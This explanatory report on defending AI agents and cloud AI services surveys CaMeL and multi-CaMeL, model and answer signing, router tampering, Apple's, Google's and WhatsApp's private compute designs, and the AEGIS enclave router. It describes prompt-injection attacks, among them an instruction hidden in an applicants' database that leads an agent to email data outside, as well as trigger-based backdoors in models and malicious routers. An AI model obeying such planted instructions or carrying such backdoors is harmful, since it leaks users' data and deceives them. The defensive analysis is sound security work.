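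Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's own message is trustworthy. This assumption fails for the advertisers' "Summarize with AI" links, which put the advertiser's words in the user's message. A system that trusted the whole message would treat those words as the user's.

The labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no extra rules for individual tools, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction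 and added the email to its plan.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never sees the untrusted data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap rarely mattered in the benchmark's attacks, but an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could deliberately exploit it, as the researchers did. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the unprotected system, though the loss was small for the strongest models.

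Other 2026 successors to CaMeL address different weaknesses. CaMeL applies its rules only when a tool is about to run, so *CaMeLoT* also checks the plan before any of it runs. *CapLite* is designed for small models and doesn't rely on the model to write any part of the security mechanism.

### False facts in an answer the user requested

None of these systems guarantees that a summary is true. If the attackers change a reporting deadline on the regulator's page from 1 March to 1 April, the agent will fetch the page, summarise it and email the wrong date to the manager, even though it uses only the tools and recipient that the employee chose. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of an email that makes the isolated model produce an empty summary.

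A stricter rule could require the content of the message to be trusted as well. This would stop the agent from sending the wrong date, but also from sending a correct summary of an untrusted page. It is better to check important facts with an independent source, such as a letter from the regulator or a phone call to its office.

The problem is more serious when a false fact determines an action. Suppose the employee asks her agent to pay the regulator's annual fee to the account shown on the regulator's website, and the attackers have replaced the account number. A good rule would hold the payment until she approved it, but she might well approve it because the number came from the regulator's genuine site. Costa and colleagues also warn that people who must approve many actions grow tired of checking them. The approval step would protect her only if she compared the number with an earlier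 invoice or another record that the attackers couldn't change.

### What a signed model proves

FIDES also assumes that the model itself is trustworthy. If a backdoor makes the planning model write a harmful plan whenever the user's request mentions a certain company, labels on web pages won't prevent it, because no web page is involved. Rules about who may read confidential data could still limit the damage.

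A company that downloads a signed model can at least check who published it. To sign a model, the publisher's software calculates a hash of each file, lists the hashes, and signs the list with a secret key. The company recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If both pass, someone with the secret key approved exactly these files. The check would expose a file that an attacker had swapped on a download site, even if only one weight had changed. The list should also include supporting files such as the chat template, which can also carry a backdoor.

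A publisher signs a model after training it, so the signature is equally valid if the weights already contain a backdoor. A signature on DeepSeek-R1 would have confirmed that the weights were DeepSeek's, but CrowdStrike would still have measured the same flaws in the code it wrote. Attackers who steal the publisher's secret key, or break into the system that uses it, can sign their own files. The altered ASUS update program was signed with genuine ASUS certificates, so it passed as ASUS's own software on every computer that received it.

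Many people also use modified copies of a model, such as ones compressed to run on a smaller machine. Compression changes the weights, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but the user then has to trust that person too.

### What a build record adds

A build record is a signed account of how someone produced a file. Luo and colleagues mention two systems for ordinary software, in-toto and SLSA, that link a finished program to its sources. A similar record for an AI model could list the training code, the starting model and a hash of each dataset. If the training system signed this record automatically, a company could tell if an employee had replaced the weights after training.

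A record of a model's training data wouldn't reveal poison in that data. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor, and a record could correctly list a dataset that contained them. The record would be more useful if researchers later found that someone had poisoned a dataset, because companies could then look up which of their models had been trained on it.

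Outsiders can sometimes rebuild ordinary software and check that they get an identical program. This is rarely practical for a large language model, because training one costs too much for most outsiders and tiny differences in how processors order their calculations can lead to different weights. Users therefore mostly have to trust whoever signed the record.

### How a provider could sign its answers

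Neither signing a model nor using CaMeL stops a router from changing a provider's answers. CaMeL's software runs whatever program arrives as the planning model's output. When Luo and colleagues had a router alter that program, the attack succeeded in 50.1% of tests.

Email has a similar problem, since messages pass through servers that could change them. DKIM, a widely used standard, lets the sender's mail system sign a message so that the recipient's system can detect changes. Luo and colleagues propose sign-c, which applies the same idea to model answers. It works as follows:

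1. The provider's system extracts the parts of the answer that determine what the agent will do. These are the tool calls, in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the field that gives the reason the model stopped.
2. It converts these parts to a standard form, hashes them, and signs the hash together with a hash of the request and the session and turn numbers.
3. The router passes on the answer and the signature.
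4. A small program on the user's computer repeats the calculation and lets the agent act only if everything matches.

The standard form is necessary because honest routers often rearrange fields or change the spacing, and these harmless changes would invalidate a signature on the exact original answer. Signing the request, session and turn along with the answer stops a router from reusing a signed answer in another conversation.

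A router could also remove the signature and make it look as if the provider never signs. The user's program therefore needs a list, in advance, of the providers that sign and their public keys. It can get this information directly from each provider's website, or the program's developer can include it in the installation. If the router's operator also supplies the program, the user needs another way to check it.

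In tests, sign-c rejected all 411 altered programming answers and none of the 694 answers that had not been tampered with. If those 694 answers were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 0.4%. The check added about three milliseconds to answers that typically took nearly 18 seconds. However, the untampered answers passed through only one router program, and the tests didn't include answers that a router had converted between two providers' formats.

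Like the limits on untrusted pages, the signature check doesn't depend on detecting a trigger. A router that waits for the fifty-first request, or alters answers for only one customer, produces an invalid signature the first time it changes a tool call. Client-side filters can miss a harmful command that looks normal, but the signature check would reject it because the provider hadn't signed it.

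### What a signed answer leaves open

The signature in sign-c doesn't cover ordinary text, usage figures or the fields that identify the model. A router could change a date in a written summary, or report more tokens than the customer used. It might also be able to substitute a cheaper model from the same provider, unless the provider used a separate key for each model. Some agents run code from the text of an answer, and sign-c would have to be extended to protect them. CaMeL's planning program may need this extension, since the altered code in the researchers' test was in a Python block, not a tool call.

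Signing also leaves messages readable to the router. Luo and colleagues add encryption that hides the content but not the model's name, which the router needs to forward the request. A router can always refuse to forward a message, but the user would notice.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the answer is good. If a hacked page causes the model to send an email, or a backdoor makes it write insecure code, the provider will still sign the resulting tool call because its model produced it.

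### Does any provider sign its answers?

No major provider appears to have offered signed answers by November 2026. In April, Liu and colleagues wrote that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the user's software and the model. In May, Luo and colleagues wrote that providers attached no tags that users could check; in their tests, they ran the signing system themselves. Wu and colleagues, who tested relays in October, mention signed answers as a research proposal that needs support from a provider or a relay.

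The overhead of signing answers is unlikely to be the main obstacle to adoption. Luo and colleagues estimate that a provider would need one key pair, plus a signature for each answer, and could send each signature in an extra header that older software would ignore. The researchers told Anthropic and other affected companies about the problem and proposed a fix, but don't report that any company plans to adopt it. Xie and colleagues argue that customers can't assume providers will add such features, and so propose securing the router itself with attested hardware.

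## Can a service be built so that no single user can be singled out?

An attack aimed at one person or company needs a detail that distinguishes the target from everyone else. Designers can build an AI service whose operator never receives such a detail, or one in which treating one user differently would leave public evidence. Either approach helps against a threat that signed answers don't address, since a provider could give one customer an altered model whose answers would still carry valid signatures.

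Apple called this goal non-targetability when it announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024. PCC handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* defines non-targetability to mean that attackers can't go after chosen users' data without attempting a broad compromise of the system, which is likely to be detected. In a traditional cloud service, every server may hold credentials for the entire user database, so an intruder who controls one server could look up any user.

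### How a request reaches Apple's servers

Suppose a phone needs PCC to summarise an email. Apple and Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, describe a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The phone identifies itself to Apple, which checks that it may use PCC and gives it a pass. Apple signs the pass with a blind signature, a method of signing something without seeing it. Apple can later confirm that the signature is genuine but can't tell which phone received that pass.
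2. From then on, the phone communicates through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's network address but can't read the messages. Apple's servers see only the relay's address.
3. The phone uses its pass to get a batch of single-use tokens, also blindly signed. It attaches one to each request to show that it is allowed to use the service.
4. A load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, offers the phone a small set of them. It doesn't know whose phone is asking, so it can't steer a chosen person to a compromised server.
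5. Each server supplies an attestation, a signed statement from its hardware about which software it is running. The phone encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in a public log.
6. One of these servers decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

An attacker who controlled only Apple's load balancer could not pick out targets with an address list like the one used against the Polish banks, because every request comes from the relay's address. They would also have to control the relay.

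The log would also reveal if Apple ran altered software for one person. That person's phone would refuse to use the software unless the log listed it, and anyone can read the log. Nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence. Apple promises to publish each version of the software within 90 days of logging it, so researchers may have to wait before they can examine a new one.

None of this removes identifying details from the request itself. An email usually contains its recipient's name, and the server has to read the email to summarise it. An attacker who had compromised a server could search incoming requests for a name, but would see only a small share of all requests. Suppose each phone encrypts each request for 10 randomly chosen servers out of 1,000, and the attacker controls one. The attacker could decrypt about 1% of requests. If the target sent 100 requests, the attacker would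 have a 63% chance of being able to decrypt at least one, but couldn't choose which.

A backdoor in the model's weights would be worse, because every server would run it. Hiding the sender's address and account wouldn't stop the model from reacting to a name in the email.

### Single-use tokens that worked more than once

Dittmar and colleagues tested whether Apple's system follows its own description. They analysed the software on Apple devices, then altered the stored passes and tokens to see how the servers responded. The devices did use the published protocol, but the researchers found several gaps:

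- The same single-use token worked for between two and five requests.
- The servers accepted a token from one device with a pass from another, although Apple's documentation said they checked that the two belonged together.
- The servers didn't check the signature on the pass, although Apple's published code includes that check.
- An extra value stored with each token allows the server that processes a request to link it to others made with the same pass.

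The first three mainly weaken Apple's protection against abuse of the service, and an attacker would still need a valid token. The last is more relevant to targeting, because if a server could link a user's requests, a name in one would reveal who sent the others. Only the processing server receives everything needed to link them, so an attacker would have to compromise that server or get altered software into the log.

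Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks. Outsiders also can't verify Apple's programs by rebuilding them from source code, so they have to analyse the compiled versions.

### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google's Private AI Compute also uses blindly signed tokens and sends requests through relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises 100 person-days of work.

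The main difference from Apple's design is who checks the servers. An iPhone compares each server's attestation with the public log itself. A device using Google's service trusts a key built into its software, and Google's central systems let a server use that key only after checking the server's attestation. Google, acting as an organisation, could therefore approve an altered server that copied users' data, and only the relays would protect individual users from targeting. Anderson and colleagues consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because Google designs the chips that process the data. They conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee.

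Google publishes hashes of its server programs. But when NCC Group did its review, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could verify that the servers were running the right software. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations.

Relays don't hide when a request arrives. A device contacts Google under its own identity to get a token, and its anonymous request follows soon afterwards. If nobody else is using the service, Google can match the two. More users make matching harder, but someone who regularly uploads unusually large documents might still stand out over time. The auditors rated this attack difficult to carry out but called timing the most prominent remaining privacy risk, partly because a single insider could try the attack with little chance of detection. Google replied that its many users create enough noise to resist it.

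Google could also identify users by working with Cloudflare or Fastly. The auditors thought this would most likely happen through a court order.

WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises messages and suggests wording. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) lists non-targetability among its requirements and describes a similar combination of relays, anonymous credentials and attestation. As with Apple, the user's device checks the server's software, using a log held by a third party.

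An audit before launch found that Meta could have got around the relays by giving users different encryption keys. WhatsApp's app fetched its keys directly from Meta, which could in theory have given malicious ones to chosen users, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. Meta fixed this during the audit. If only one person has a particular key, any message encrypted with it must come from that person, even if the key isn't malicious and a relay hides their network address. A second audit, summarised in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists two ways changing keys could reveal users' identities. Meta's design has phones fetch encryption keys from another company's servers, which should make it harder to give one user a special key.

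An altered instruction to the model could single out a user as effectively as altered software. NCC Group (2025) also audited WhatsApp's service, and its review included the public proofs that cover the model's prompts as well as the server software.

| | Apple | Google | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the relay | Another company | Cloudflare and Fastly | Another company |
| Who checks the server's software | The user's device, against a public log | Google's central systems | The user's device, against a third party's log |
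| A weakness that could help single out users | The processing server can link requests | Timing can connect a request to a device | Meta could have given chosen users different keys (fixed) |

All three designs depend on the relay company not sharing what it knows with the AI provider. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that both WhatsApp audits reached this conclusion about Meta and its partners, including Fastly and Cloudflare.

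### AEGIS: a router that can't read its customers' requests

A commercial router can't easily use Apple's approach, because its operator has to know which customer to bill. In AEGIS, a design that Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, the operator still knows who the customer is but can't read or change what the customer sends and receives. The code that handles messages runs in an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Billing, account selection and management run outside the enclave.

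Before using the enclave, the customer or their coding agent reads its program's source code and rebuilds the program. They then confirm that the result has the same hash as the version the operator has entered in a public log.

At the start of each session, a small program on the customer's computer sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing that number, the hash of the program it is running and the hash of the certificate for this connection. The random number rules out an old attestation, and the certificate hash shows that the connection ends inside the enclave. If anything fails to match, the customer's program doesn't send the request. Some earlier routers with attested hardware let customers check only after they had sent the request, when a dishonest operator could already have copied it.

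Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of attack on an ordinary router and on AEGIS:

- rewriting a tool call
- replacing a package name with that of a malicious lookalike
- making either change only when a trigger is met
- searching requests for passwords and keys

All four attacks worked on the ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked them all. The operator can still count a customer's requests or look up the account number, but can't change an answer when the trigger is met. The operator also can't send the request to an address of their own, because the enclave's program contains the list of permitted destinations.

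The part of AEGIS that customers have to trust is 851 lines long, short enough for one person to review. By a broader count, it is 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source system. To test how easy the code is to check, the researchers planted ten security flaws in it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The researchers treat this as a pilot. A skilled author might hide a flaw better than they did.

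AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, while the model took about a second to respond. The same relay code running without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for about 2 milliseconds of the delay. For a 4-megabyte request, the median delay was 183 milliseconds.

The operator still learns the customer's account, the provider, the size and timing of each message, and the number of tokens used. Many services send an answer a few characters at a time, and researchers have previously reconstructed text from the sizes of the encrypted pieces. A router's operator is better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper, because all the traffic passes through their machine. Padding the pieces to a standard size would help, but Xie and colleagues haven't added it.

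An operator could also single out one customer by delaying or refusing their requests. The customer would probably notice this, unlike an altered command.

### When a valid attestation isn't enough

Xie and colleagues write that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". If the approved program contains a backdoor, the enclave will run it and the attestation will still be valid. Someone still has to read the code, so its length matters.

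The WhatsApp audit also found that an attestation may not cover everything that affects the program. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some settings after the hardware had calculated the program's hash. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run extra code that copied users' messages, and phones would still have accepted the attestation. The machine hosting the enclave could also have presented fake devices to it and used them to read its memory.

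The attestations also lacked a random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its attestation and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely. AEGIS avoids this weakness by sending a new random number for each session.

Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta resolved 16 and partly addressed four. It explained why it left the other eight, which were minor, unfixed. The auditors blamed mistakes in building and deploying the system, not the basic idea of protected hardware, but they expected other companies to make similar mistakes.

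Physical attacks raise a more basic objection, because they target the hardware that signs the attestation. Trail of Bits notes that researchers have recently published such attacks on protected hardware from AMD and Intel, and that AMD's technology isn't designed to withstand all of them. Guarding the data centre may not be enough. According to heise online, an attacker could originally have used an AMD processor compromised elsewhere to impersonate WhatsApp's system. Meta responded by restricting which processors the system would trust.

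Apple faced the same issue when it extended PCC to Google's data centres in 2026, using Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a public record of every machine in the service, which should exclude a processor that an attacker controls elsewhere. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestations that rely on at least two independent manufacturers, so breaking one company's hardware shouldn't be enough. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a preview over the summer.

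Xie and colleagues say AEGIS isn't meant to stop physical attacks. Their prototype runs in Amazon's cloud, where a router's operator wouldn't normally have access to the machine, so the customer has to trust Amazon instead. In Apple's design, non-targetability limits the damage if the hardware protection fails. Someone who breaks open one server can read some people's requests but can't direct a particular person's requests to it.

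### Should an AI agent identify itself to websites?

A company can't force every website its agents visit to run on attested hardware, but it can limit what those sites learn about the visitor. The fingerprinting studies suggest that a site can tell an agent from a human more easily than from other copies of the same product. If the agent also fetches pages through its vendor's shared servers, the site may have no signal it could use to attack only one company's agents.

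Site owners have reasons to object to agents that hide what they are. Many sites have a file called robots.txt that lists pages automated visitors should avoid. Kang and colleagues cite research showing that AI bots often ignore it, and Cloudflare's observation that Perplexity evaded such rules by posing as ordinary users. Sites can instead actively block bots, but only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites did so in one study the paper cites.

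Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would let agents prove who operates them. The operator signs each request with a secret key and publishes the matching public key, so a website can check that a visitor claiming to be OpenAI's agent really is. The owner of an honest site could then admit trusted agents, limit how many pages they fetch and complain to the right company if one misbehaves. Agents might benefit too, since a site that recognises a welcome visitor has less reason to send it an error message or decoy page.

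A dishonest site could use the same signature for cloaking, showing a harmful page only to the real agent, because neither a person nor a security scanner can forge the signature. Researchers could no longer find the page with a crawler that imitates the agent. They would have to run the real product, which is slower and more expensive, or get the vendor's help.

But the vendor could send test visits signed with the same key. If these visits also behaved like ordinary ones, the site couldn't safely assume that a signed visitor was a customer. Signatures would therefore make it harder for outsiders to look for cloaked pages, but could make it easier for vendors that chose to.

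The added risk also depends on the agent. Many cloud-based agents already identify themselves, so an attacker would learn little new from a signature. An attacker would learn more from the signature of an agent that runs on a user's computer under an ordinary browser's name.

For attacks on a single organisation, the most important choice is whether a vendor's customers share one key or each get their own. A shared key identifies only the product, while separate keys would identify the organisation to every site its agents visited and give attackers a more reliable trigger than the IP addresses used in the Polish case. The WhatsApp auditors' concern about individual keys applies here too.

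Blindly signed tokens like Apple's might suit sites that only want to limit automated traffic. A token could show that a trusted company had vouched for the visitor without revealing which agent it was. If people's browsers used the same tokens, a site couldn't tell from the token whether the visitor was a person or an agent. But the tokens wouldn't help a publisher who wanted to keep AI agents out altogether.

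### What an assistant loses by knowing less

Even if a service hides a user's address and account, an attack can still use any name in the model's context as a trigger. A company could leave its own name and its employees' names out of its assistant's hidden instructions, and have coding agents work in folders with neutral names.

Removing these details would disable some triggers but also make the assistant less useful. If it doesn't know the user's job title, for example, it may explain things they already know. Long-term memory causes a similar conflict. PCC keeps nothing after it answers, so the phone has to resend any relevant personal history with each request, and the model reads it along with everything else.

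Because Apple deletes requests, it also can't train its models on them, as some other companies do with users' chats. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Dittmar and colleagues found PCC's model less accurate than leading competitors on general-knowledge questions, but they couldn't tell from their tests whether a lack of user data was the reason.

Xie and colleagues mention Portcullis, a system that masks sensitive parts of a request before the model sees it and restores them in the answer. This should work for a signature at the end of a letter, but less well when the answer depends on the hidden detail, such as the user's country in a question about tax. Xie and colleagues decided against masking in AEGIS because rewriting messages can break tool calls. For instance, if masking replaces a folder's name with a made-up one, a command that uses the made-up name will fail.

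A more practical approach is to include personal details only when a task needs them. According to Meta, WhatsApp's service receives only the messages the user has asked it to summarise. An agent can compare printer prices without being given the name of its user's employer. But an agent fixing a bank's payment software has to read the code, which probably contains the bank's name.
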